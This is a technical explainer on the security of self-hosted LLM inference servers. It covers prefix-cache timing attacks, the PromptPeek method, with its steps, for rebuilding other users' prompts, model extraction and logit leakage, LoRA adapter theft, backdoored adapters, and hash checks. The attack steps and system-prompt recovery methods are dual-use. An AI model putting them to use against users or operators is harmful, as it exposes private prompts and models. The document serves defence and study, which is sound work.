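A user with a valid key can sometimes confirm a guess about what another user has sent, and researchers have rebuilt whole prompts in laboratory tests. The cause is the prefix cache, which vLLM and SGLang share among all callers by default to avoid repeating computation. The attack doesn't require a coding error, unlike the memory leak in Ollama's model conversion.

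### Why a cached prefix shortens the wait

A model processes the whole prompt before writing its answer one token at a time. For each prompt token, it calculates intermediate results that depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts with the same opening therefore produce the same results for that opening. If the server can reuse those results, the first token of the answer arrives sooner.

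vLLM stores these results in blocks, typically of 16 tokens. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, it labels each block with a hash of the block's own tokens and the previous block's hash, so a block matches only if everything before it matches too. vLLM caches only full blocks. If two prompts share their first 40 tokens, the second can reuse two blocks, or 32 tokens. Blocks stay in the cache after a request ends, until the server needs the memory and discards the least recently used ones.

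Suppose a server processes 5,000 prompt tokens a second. It needs about 200 milliseconds to process a new 1,000-token prefix, and it saves nearly all of that time if the prefix is already in the cache. Caching one 16-token block saves only 3.2 milliseconds, which ordinary variation in network or queueing delay can hide.

### Testing a guess

Suppose a company's assistant puts an uploaded document before the user's question. An employee with a copy of a confidential draft contract could upload it and measure the time to the first token. If the answer starts much sooner than it does for a new document of the same length, someone else has probably uploaded the contract recently.

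The employee doesn't learn who uploaded it or what they asked. The guess also has to match from the first token, so this works best on known documents and fixed forms. On a form, most of the text is the same for everyone and already in the cache, so a correct guess at one name may save only the time it takes to process one block.

A wrong guess also goes into the cache, so the same guess will be fast the next time, whatever other users have sent. The attacker has to wait for the server to discard the cached guess before repeating the test.

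#### The figure behind CVE-2025-46570

vLLM's developers disclosed this problem in May 2025 as CVE-2025-46570. OSV's *Potential Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability in vLLM’s Chunk-Based Prefix Caching* describes their test, which used vLLM 0.5.1 and a quantized Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters on one Nvidia A100 card with 40 GB of memory. They report the result as an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen uncached request takes longer than a randomly chosen cached one. A value of 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.571 for a one-token prefix and 0.99 for eight tokens.

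vLLM's security guide repeats the 0.99 figure without an important condition. The developers had reduced the block size to two tokens. With 16-token blocks, eight matching tokens don't fill a block, so the server reuses nothing. A large model on a single card also processes prompts slowly, which makes each cached token save more time. The advisory doesn't mention any other traffic, so the server may have been idle.

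MITRE's *vLLM's Chunk-Based Prefix Caching Vulnerable to Potential Timing Side-Channel* (2025) gives the flaw a low severity score of 2.6 out of 10. The attacker needs user-level access to the server, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46570*, but every user of a shared server has that. The advisory lists version 0.9.0 as fixed, but the fix is an optional request field, so an operator who updates and changes nothing else still has a cache that all users share.

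### Does it work on a busy server?

In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured the timing signal on a vLLM server while real people were using it. The server ran an eight-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia GB10, a chip for small desktop machines. Abu Bakar used only prepared test prompts and did not try to recover users' prompts.

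| Test | Other traffic | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM's advisory, eight-token prefix | Not stated | 0.99 |
| Abu Bakar | Real users only | 0.650 |
| Abu Bakar | Real users, plus test traffic during about 61% of each measurement | 0.531 |
| Abu Bakar | Real users, plus almost constant test traffic | 0.574 |

Traffic can't explain the whole gap between 0.99 and 0.650, because the model, hardware and prompts also differed. But in Abu Bakar's own results, extra traffic brought the signal close to chance. A similar drop occurred when vLLM ran across two machines. Two trials with SGLang were inconclusive.

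With real users only, a single comparison gave the right answer 69.5% of the time, and a majority vote over nine comparisons would raise that to 89.5%. At the worst point for the attacker, the nine-comparison vote would be right only 56.2% of the time. Both nine-comparison figures may overstate the attacker's accuracy, because the attacker can't easily get nine fresh tests of one guess.

An operator still shouldn't rely on traffic for protection. In Abu Bakar's first trial, on the same server, the cached request was faster in 88% of comparisons, possibly because traffic was lighter then. An attacker can also wait until traffic is light.

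### Rebuilding a prompt from the order of replies

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, a peer-reviewed paper from the NDSS security conference, describe an attack called PromptPeek that doesn't depend on measuring small delays. They tested SGLang with a scheduling policy that serves the waiting request with the longest cached prefix first. The order of the replies then shows which guess was right:

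1. The attacker has already recovered "Imagine you are" and uses another model to list likely next words, such as "a", "an" and "the".
2. The attacker fills the queue with dummy requests that end in an unlikely symbol, sends one request for each candidate word, and then sends more dummies.
3. The victim's prompt continues with "an", so the request ending in "an" has as long a cached prefix as the dummies and keeps its place among them. The server answers the wrong candidates last.
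4. The attacker adds "an" to the recovered text and starts again.

The tests used simulated users of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on an A100 with 80 GB of memory. With no prior knowledge, the attack fully recovered 899 of 1,000 short instructions, but only 56 of 180 more irregular prompts from an online marketplace. The paper's 95% average success rate also counts partial recoveries.

The attack was much more effective when the attacker knew the template and needed only the details a user had filled in. It then fully recovered those details for 170 of the 180 marketplace prompts. In one example, 60 guesses revealed a user's gender, age, weight and height. An attacker could realistically know the template, because people who use the same application often share one.

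However, the 60 guesses don't include the dummy requests. The server ran up to 16 requests at once, and the attacker needs to send more than 16 dummies before each guess and more than 16 after it. Testing one guess at a time would therefore take over 2,000 requests. A limit on each user's requests would slow the attack, perhaps until the server had discarded the victim's prompt. With more than 200 simulated users, the attack recovered less text because other users' requests pushed the victim's prompt out of memory sooner.

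PromptPeek works one token at a time because SGLang can match single tokens. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) simulated another token-by-token attack, which needed about 119 queries per recovered token. The paper suggests that SGLang share only larger groups of tokens, as vLLM does with its blocks. An attacker would then have to guess a whole group correctly, which is hard for free text but may be easy if a template supplies most of the group.

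### What vLLM's cache salt does

A caller can add a value called `cache_salt` to a request, and vLLM includes it in the hash of the first block. Each later block's hash depends on the previous one, so a different salt changes every hash. Two requests can therefore share blocks only if they have the same salt.

The salt has to be secret. If Alice's salt is "alice", Bob can guess it, send it with his guesses, and test her prompts as before. vLLM's developers recommend a random 256-bit value.

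vLLM's page on prefix caching claims that salting protects users "without compromising performance", but its security guide says that salting makes the cache less efficient. The security guide is right wherever users share a long opening. Suppose twenty employees use an assistant with 2,000 tokens of standard instructions. Without salts, the server can process the instructions once and keep one copy. With a salt for each employee, it processes and stores them twenty times. At 5,000 tokens a second, that adds about 0.4 seconds to each person's first request. Later turns in the same conversation can still use the cache.

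Employees can avoid this by sharing one salt, but they can then test guesses about one another's prompts. In *Cache Salting for Secure and Flexible Prefix Caching in vLLM* (April 2025), dr75 proposed using a separate salt for each message. Everyone could then share the standard instructions, colleagues could share a document, and each person's question would stay private. dr75 suggested starting with a single salt because it was simpler to build, and vLLM's documentation still describes only that version.

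SafeKV, a research system described in *Mirage* (2026), isolates only the private content it detects and lets users share the rest of the cache. This is faster than complete separation, but other users can still try to guess any private text the detector misses. An operator can also turn prefix caching off. According to an answer in the vLLM forum thread *Kv cache when disable Prefix Caching*, vLLM then reuses nothing between requests. This slows long conversations because the server must reprocess the whole history at every turn.

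### Leaks that a salt may not stop

A request to vLLM can include a `uuid` identifier for each image or other media item. vLLM uses the identifier to find the item in its caches, so it doesn't have to hash a large file each time. If two callers use the same identifier for different files, vLLM uses the file that arrived first for both callers.

For example, an application might name each user's first upload "image-1". Alice uploads a medical scan, and Bob later uploads a photo of a receipt. When Bob asks what his picture shows, the model may describe Alice's scan. Bob gets a wrong answer and learns something private without measuring any delays. Someone who knows or guesses Alice's identifier could also do this on purpose.

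The simplest protection is to omit the identifier, because vLLM then identifies the item by its contents. An application that needs identifiers should generate long random ones. vLLM also recommends adding a cache salt, but a salt alone may not be enough, because the collision affects three caches and the documentation describes the salt as part of only the prefix cache.

A salt also doesn't protect against flaws in how the server handles memory. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026) describes an error in vLLM's code for expanding quantized GGUF weights. The code reserved space for a full result but filled only part of it, and the rest could still contain data from other users' requests. NixOS lists versions from 0.5.5 until 0.23.1rc0 as affected. The leftover data would end up among the model's weights, so recovering a readable prompt from it is probably much harder than confirming a guess.

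### llama-server and Ollama

llama.cpp also reuses the results of earlier prompts. *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* describes an option, `--cache-reuse`, that sets how many tokens have to match. The saving can be large. Abu Bakar cites measurements from *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) in which the ratio of cached to uncached time was 0.093 for llama.cpp on Apple hardware and 0.22 for vLLM on an A100. These figures show how visible a cached prompt can be, but not whether one user can detect another's.

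llama-server and Ollama probably have no equivalent of vLLM's salt, so an operator should assume that they don't separate users. A simple test can check this on any server. At a quiet time, send a long new prompt from one account, send it again from a second account, and then send a different new prompt of the same length from the second account. If the repeated prompt is clearly faster than the different one, the accounts share a cache. Running a separate server process for each group would keep their caches apart, but each process needs memory for its own copy of the model.

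### Why the application has to set the boundary

None of this matters on a server with one user, or on a team server where everyone is allowed to read everyone else's prompts. vLLM's developers advise operators of such servers to leave out the salt to keep the full benefit of the cache.

But a server with a single client may still have many users. A web application usually sends all its users' requests with the same API key, so the inference server can't tell the users apart. Commercial services have the same limitation. In late 2024, Gu tested 17 of them and found that seven shared cached prompts between customers. According to dr75, OpenAI limits sharing to a single organisation, which separates companies from one another but not the users of one company's application.

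The application knows who has logged in, so it has to supply the salt. It should create a random salt for each user or trusted group, store it on its own server, and add it to every request. It should also overwrite any salt or media identifier from the user's browser. If employees call vLLM directly, the gateway that checks their keys can add the salt, so that nobody loses protection by forgetting it. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes a similar design that ties cached results to the authenticated caller. If members of a group can see their shared salt, the operator should replace it whenever somebody leaves.

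## Does model extraction matter when the weights are already public?

An unmodified open-weight model has no secret parameters to extract, because anyone can download its weights. Extraction can matter if the owner has added something private, such as further training on company data. Even then, a thief who can use the server's push function or access its files will usually get a better copy, with much less effort, than one who sends queries.

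People use the phrase "model theft" for three different activities:

| Activity | What the thief does | What the thief gets |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter extraction | Calculates weights from the model's answers | Some or all of the model's actual numbers |
| Imitation | Trains another model on the answers | A different model that behaves similarly |
| Copying | Takes the model's files | An exact duplicate |

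Model extraction means using a model's answers to recover its parameters or imitate it, whereas a thief who copies the model's files doesn't need its answers.

### From simple equations to one layer of a language model

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) extracted small models from commercial prediction services. They had trained these models themselves as stand-ins for a victim's. One type, logistic regression, multiplies each of its *d* inputs by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. The services returned that probability, which an attacker can convert back into the sum. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the *d* weights and the constant, so *d* + 1 queries are normally enough to find them all.

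Suppose a model adds a constant to the weighted sum of two inputs. If the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce 0.5, 2.5 and −0.5, the constant must be 0.5, the first weight 2 and the second −1. Researchers needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to duplicate a digit-recognition model on Amazon's service.

A language model has far more parameters, in many layers that don't reduce to linear equations, so imitating it is easier than solving for its weights. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (2019), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues imitated a question-answering model built on BERT, a language model that Google had published. They sent it Wikipedia passages with nonsensical questions and trained their own copy of BERT on the answers. The imitation cost an estimated $115 and scored 86.1 out of 100 on real questions, compared with 90.6 for the original.

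Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, went back to calculating parameters and recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models. To choose the next token, a language model first turns the text into a list of *h* numbers, its hidden state *s*. The last layer multiplies this state by a matrix *W*, which has *h* columns and one row for each of the *V* tokens in the vocabulary:

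*z* = *W* · *s*

The result, *z*, contains one score for each token, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. In the smallest LLaMA model, *V* is 32,000 and *h* is 4,096. The model produces 32,000 scores, but they depend on only 4,096 numbers, and an attacker who can see the scores can use this:

1. The attacker sends more than *h* random prompts and records the full list of scores for each.
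2. The attacker puts the lists side by side in a matrix *Q*. Every list is *W* times some hidden state, so *Q* can have at most *h* independent columns.
3. The attacker calculates the singular values of *Q*, which measure how much the lists vary in each independent direction. About *h* of them are large, and the rest are close to zero. Counting the large ones gives *h*.
4. The same calculation produces a matrix equal to *W* · *G*, where *G* is an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix.

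With *h* = 1 and three tokens, for example, the lists might be (2, −1, 3), (4, −2, 6) and (10, −5, 15). They are all multiples of one list, so the attacker learns that *h* is 1 and knows *W* except for its scale. With a larger *h*, the unknown *G* replaces the unknown scale. The attacker can't work out *G* by sending more queries, because a model with the last layer *W* · *G* and hidden states adjusted to match would give the same scores.

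Commercial services don't return a score for every token. OpenAI's service returned log probabilities for the top five tokens and let callers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five along with the token that normally ranked first. They then subtracted the bias to get the four tokens' scores relative to that token's score.

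Recovering the last layer cost $4 for OpenAI's ada model and $12 for babbage. Carlini and colleagues estimated a cost of about $2,000 for one version of GPT-3.5, for which they recovered only the hidden dimension *h*. OpenAI confirmed the sizes, and both OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the method to other layers, and no immediate practical consequences of learning this one.

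They also tested the method on LLaMA and other open-weight models, where they could compare the result with the real weights. In the smallest LLaMA model, *W* has 131 million parameters, about 2% of the total. At four scores per query, an attacker would need about 33 million queries to recover it, and would still not know *G*. Downloading the model gives the attacker all the parameters without any queries.

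### What the newest results add

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) extends the calculation to a detail of how models scale their hidden states. It gives a procedure for fitting a high-dimensional ellipse to a model's log probabilities. The ellipse can serve as the model's signature, so this result may be more useful for checking which model a server runs than for stealing one.

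*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) cites a 2025 proof by Liu and Moitra that an attacker who can choose how the text begins could learn any "low-rank" language model in polynomial time, meaning that the work doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem. This result is much broader than recovering one layer, but it applies to a mathematical class of models and doesn't provide a practical way to extract a modern one.

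The most relevant new result for local servers needs no probabilities at all. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered a model's scores just from the tokens it chose. Earlier attacks could find only the differences between scores, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Computers, however, store numbers with small gaps between them, and the gaps double in size at each power of two. Rounding can therefore reveal the scores' actual size:

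| | Scores 30 and 28 | Scores 29.875 and 27.875 |
|---|---|---|
| First token, with a bias of 2 | 32 | 31.875 |
| Second token, with a bias of about 4.0000014, before rounding | 32.0000014 | 31.8750014 |
| Second token after rounding | 32 | 31.8750019 |
| Token the server chooses | The first, if it wins ties | The second |

The two columns have identical probabilities, but the attacker can tell them apart by the server's choice. With at most 52 such queries, the attacker can recover the exact scores of two tokens. The method worked for all 128 test inputs on each of vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. In a separate experiment, the researchers recovered the last layer of a very small model, with 32,768 parameters, again except for an unknown transformation.

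The attack requires a server that accepts biases, always picks the highest-scoring token and gives the same result each time. A server can block this leak by subtracting the highest score from all the others before it adds any bias. The tests on the three servers used Qwen3-0.6B, an open-weight model, so the researchers could have calculated the same scores on their own computer. The result matters to owners of private models, who can't rely on hiding probabilities if callers can still set biases.

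Researchers studying imitation also use public models as stand-ins for private ones. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six ways of training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the answers of a 70-billion-parameter one. With 1,000 queries each, the imitations averaged between 55.8% and 61.1% on six tests. The researchers also tested four methods with different numbers of queries, and two produced less accurate models with 10,000 queries than with 100.

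### The argument about public weights

The case for ignoring extraction on an ordinary local server has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Extraction harms a model's owner only if it reveals something secret.
2. The parameters of an unmodified open-weight model are public.
3. Querying such a model therefore reveals no secret parameters.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, an attacker may extract a model to avoid paying for queries, learn about the training data, or practise getting past a spam filter. They write that all these aims involve an "inherent assumption of secrecy". If the model is public, an attacker can do all three with a downloaded copy.

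Even when the weights are public, a company may want to hide which model it uses, and queries can help a rival identify it. This is a real but minor secret, and learning it doesn't mean extracting the model's parameters. Extraction queries also use the owner's computing time, but a stranger's queries for any other purpose would use it just as much.

The second premise depends on the word "unmodified". A stranger can't tell from a name such as "llama3" whether the owner has trained the model further, but the owner normally knows. The conclusion is only about parameters, so it doesn't mean an open endpoint is safe.

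Security guides often don't distinguish between public and secret weights. Cisco lists model extraction among the risks of exposed servers, because attackers "can reconstruct model parameters by querying an exposed ML server repeatedly". But the models it found most often on the 214 servers that answered were Mistral and LLaMA, whose parameters are public. TechRadar's *Hundreds of LLM servers left exposed online* repeated the warning without addressing whether the weights were secret.

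Cisco's warning may still apply to a few of the servers. The rarest model names seemed to belong to models that the owners had trained or customised, and some names were enough to identify the owner. Cisco didn't test whether anyone could extract those models. On an Ollama server with no proxy, extraction would be unnecessary because the push function can send the complete model.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) discusses extraction as a threat to companies that sell access to a model and keep its weights private. The warning makes more sense in that original setting, and may have been carried over from there into lists of risks for self-hosted servers.

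### What if the owner has changed or added something?

| What the owner runs | What is secret | What queries can expose | What the push function or stolen files expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quantized copy of a public model | Normally nothing | Nothing secret | Nothing secret |
| A privately fine-tuned model | The new weights, and perhaps the training data | Behaviour to imitate; possibly the last layer; memorised training text | The whole model |
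| A public model with a private LoRA adapter | The adapter, and perhaps its training data | Behaviour to imitate; some facts about the adapter | The adapter |
| A public model with a private system prompt | The prompt | Often the prompt or its main points | The prompt, if the owner saved it with the model |
| A public model that answers from company documents | The documents | Passages, if the attacker can query the application | No documents, unless the thief also gets the application's files |
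| A model with a restricted licence | Nothing, if anyone can accept the terms and download it | Nothing secret | The weights, without accepting the terms |
| A public model too large for the attacker to run | Nothing | Nothing secret, but the attacker gets to use the model | Nothing secret |

Quantizing a public model creates no new secret, because anyone can round the same weights by the same method. Quantizing a private model might even help an attacker. Carlini and colleagues point out that only one version of the last layer would consist entirely of permitted rounded values, which could in principle remove the uncertainty about *G*. But finding that version is, in general, a very hard computational problem.

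If public weights carry a restricted licence, copying them from an exposed server raises a legal question more than a security one, because the weights were not secret. Someone who copies them this way could avoid accepting the developer's terms, and the server's owner may be breaking those terms by distributing copies.

If a model is too large for the attacker's computer, an open server is mainly useful to them as free computing power. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, and not everyone can afford the hardware for that. The attacker could also train a smaller model on the server's answers, but they could get the same answers by renting a machine for a few days to run the public weights.

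#### Private prompts and documents

According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), system prompts contain business logic and safety rules, and attackers can often recover them through conversation. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) describes how to infer a hidden prompt from several of the service's answers, so an attacker may not need the model to repeat the prompt. The method uses a copy of the model, which an attacker can download if the weights are public, so publishing the weights can make a private prompt easier to recover.

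Log probabilities make hidden prompts easier to recover. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) reconstructs them from the log probabilities of a fixed set of tokens at each step. An application that doesn't need log probabilities or biases shouldn't expose them to its users. It is still safer to assume that users can learn the system prompt, so it should contain no passwords or customer data.

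An application that searches company files may quote them to anyone it accepts as a user. A stranger who reaches only the model server can't request those files, but may be able to confirm a guess about them by timing the server's responses if it uses a shared prefix cache.

### Copying a private model

Oligo's *More Models, More ProbLLMs*, published in October 2024, reported the open push function as a vulnerability. Ollama's maintainers disputed that and recommended a proxy, as they do for adding logins. Oligo would prefer Ollama to move its management functions to a separate port, as two other inference servers, TorchServe and Triton, do. An owner could then open the chat port without letting people copy the model.

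LeakIX names both pull and push as ways to steal weights, but only push sends them out of the server. An 8 GB fine-tuned model takes about 11 minutes to upload at 100 megabits a second. The thief gets an exact copy of every layer, which no query attack on a language model has achieved. LeakIX also found some exposed servers with more than 30 models.

vLLM and llama-server have no push function, so a thief has to get at the files some other way, for example through a backup or a shared folder. An owner of a private model should protect all the copies, including those on the machine that trained it. For Ollama, Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* recommends watching for unauthorised use of the pull and push routes.

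### How small is an adapter?

A LoRA adapter leaves the base model's weights as they are and adds a correction to some of them. Suppose one matrix in the base model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 parameters. A rank-16 adapter replaces that matrix, *M*, with

*M* + *A* · *B*ᵀ

where *A* and *B* each have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and ᵀ means that *B*'s rows and columns swap places. Together, *A* and *B* have 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters, less than 1% of the original matrix. If the owner adapts four such matrices in each of 32 layers, the whole adapter has 16.8 million parameters and takes up about 34 MB at 16 bits each. A thief could copy it in a few seconds and combine it with the public base model.

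The adapter's small size doesn't make it easy to calculate from the model's answers, because its corrections are usually deep inside the network and each answer depends on all of them at once. No number of queries could show which *A* and *B* the owner has, since many pairs have the same product, but any of those pairs would work for a thief.

Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do PEFT Adaptations Leak Structure?*, studied what queries do reveal. They sent the same inputs to a public base model and to a version with a private adaptation, then compared the answers. Most of their tests used models that sort text into categories, and the results depended heavily on what the server returned:

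- With full scores, they identified the type of adaptation in 21 of 24 cases for one base model and 8 of 12 for another. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time.
- With only the final category, they did no better than chance. With ordinary generated text, they did little or no better.
- With full scores, they could usually tell whether two services used the same private adapter or two separately trained ones. The AUC was 0.940, though they tested only five services.

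The last result could help an owner who suspects somebody is using a stolen adapter, but it didn't help the researchers build a working copy. An adapter trained with the structure they had inferred reached 35.6% accuracy. Ordinary imitation followed by conversion to an adapter reached 51.7%, but took more than four times as much training.

An adapter can also reveal something about its training data. In *W2T* (2026), a simple classifier used the weights of adapters to predict attributes of their training data, such as which facial features appeared in a set of photographs. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) tested whether an adapter's weights or the adapted model's answers reveal more about the subject of the training data. Predictions from answers to 200 neutral prompts were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 41.7% for predictions from the weights and 20% for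 chance. The more cautious error range for the weights includes chance, so the evidence that answers reveal the subject is stronger. An owner who wants to hide that a model was trained on medical records, for example, can't rely on protecting the adapter file alone.

### Does knowing the base model make extraction easier?

The answer depends partly on which layers are private. Suppose the owner has trained only a new last layer on top of a public model. The attacker can run the public layers on their own hardware and calculate the hidden state *s* for every prompt. If the server returns the scores *z*, the only unknown in *z* = *W* · *s* is *W*, and *h* independent prompts are enough to solve for it. Because the attacker knows the real hidden states, the matrix *G* is no longer a problem. Carlini and colleagues attribute an attack on this kind of model to a 2021 paper by Zanella-Béguelin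 and others.

If the owner has instead adapted only the middle layers, the last layer is still the published one, so an attacker who recovers it learns nothing new.

The evidence on imitation is mixed. Krishna and colleagues found that starting from a pretrained language model made a large difference. A model trained from scratch on the stolen answers scored at most 58.9 out of 100, against 86.1 for one that started from the victim's own base, BERT-large. But a model that started from XLNet-large, a different and stronger base, scored higher, at 89.2. The researchers call matching the victim's architecture "a secondary concern".

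Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *StolenLoRA*, found a much larger effect when they used up to 10,000 queries to imitate image classifiers that had private adapters. On photographs of indoor scenes, the best imitation reached 96.6% of the victim's accuracy when it used the same base model as the victim, and 76.1% when it used a different one. On bird species, the same method reached 83.1% and 56.9%. The abstract suggests that 96.6% also holds for a different base model, but the results table gives it only for the same one.

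The two studies may not conflict. An attacker needs a good starting point, and the victim's own base model is one, though the attacker may have something better. Wang and colleagues' alternative base may have been a worse starting point for these images. Neither study tested a modern chat model with a private adapter, so they don't show how much an attacker would gain from knowing that a company's assistant uses Llama.

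#### Can an owner stop imitation?

Imitation requires many queries, each of which may look normal, so *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) treats detection as monitoring traffic over time. In the 2026 benchmark of imitation methods, Liu and colleagues found that two detectors recognised queries that an attack had generated from templates, but could barely tell an attack from normal use when the attacker used questions from ordinary public collections.

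Owners can also hide a watermark in the answers, which may later identify a model trained on them. The watermark doesn't prevent imitation, and in the same benchmark it often failed to carry over into the new model. Limiting each user's queries is simpler and has other benefits, although someone with many accounts can get around the limit.

### Public weights still need protection from tampering

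Publishing a model's weights removes the need to keep them confidential, but they still need protection from tampering. If an attacker replaces a public model on a company's server, for example by altering its weights or poisoning its chat template, the company loses no secret, but all its applications now depend on the attacker's version.

A public model can even make the attack easier to disguise. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes an attacker who downloads a popular adapter and, without needing the original training data, publishes a version that performs the same task but contains a backdoor. The backdoor causes harmful behavior only when a particular trigger appears in the input, so ordinary use may never reveal it.

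Inspecting the weights isn't a reliable defence against backdoors. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read one-page summaries of how adapters changed their base models and flagged none of the 48 adapters with backdoors. From summaries of other kinds of weight changes, it found 40 of 47 backdoors. For the adapters, when it received a comparison of the models' outputs, it flagged 41 of the 48 with backdoors and one of the 48 clean ones. An owner who can compare a file with the original can detect tampering without searching the weights for signs of it.

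### Checking a model by its hash

Cisco recommends checking every model against a hash or a verified origin before running it. That advice suits public models much better than the warning about extraction does. For a file from Hugging Face, an owner can follow these steps, based on instructions from Toolpry:

1. Open the publisher's page on Hugging Face and find the exact file and version under "Files and versions".
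2. Open the file's own page and copy its SHA-256 hash, a string of 64 letters and digits.
3. Calculate the hash of the local file, with `sha256sum` on Linux or `Get-FileHash` in PowerShell on Windows.
4. Compare the complete strings. Changing even one bit of the file would produce a different hash.

Large models often consist of many files. Hugging Face's `hf cache verify` command (2025) compares all of a model's local files with those in the online repository. It can also report missing files and files that the publisher never supplied.

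A matching hash proves only that the local file is the same as the publisher's, not that the publisher is honest. A third party's quantized model will never match the original developer's hash, because quantization changes the file. An owner who doesn't trust whoever quantized the model can download the original weights, check their hash and quantize them locally. A privately fine-tuned model or adapter has no public hash to compare against, so the owner should record one right after training and keep it on another machine.

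A hash of the weights file on disk doesn't cover everything that affects the model's answers. Ollama can store a chat template and a system prompt separately from the weights, and those need their own check. On vLLM, someone with access to the route for updating weights may be able to change the model in memory without changing the file. Restarting the server from a verified file would undo that change. An attacker who controls the whole machine can also replace the program that calculates the hash, so the owner should check the file on a clean machine.

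### Hiding the endpoint doesn't hide the model's weaknesses

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* lists several things an attacker can do after extracting a model, such as analysing it offline and using it to prepare further attacks. With an open-weight model, the attacker can skip the extraction and download the weights. Suppose a company uses such a model to read incoming emails and flag fraud. The attacker can run the same model on their own computer, try thousands of versions of a fraudulent email, and send the company only the one that worked best. The company's rate limits and logs would never detect the practice attempts, and blocking outside connections to the model server would not prevent them.

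The attack may still fail because the attacker probably doesn't know the company's system prompt or what other filters it uses, and private fine-tuning can change how the model responds. But the company shouldn't count on those details staying secret, particularly the prompt. It can download the model too, and it has the advantage of testing the complete system, with the real prompt and filters, before anyone sends a malicious email.
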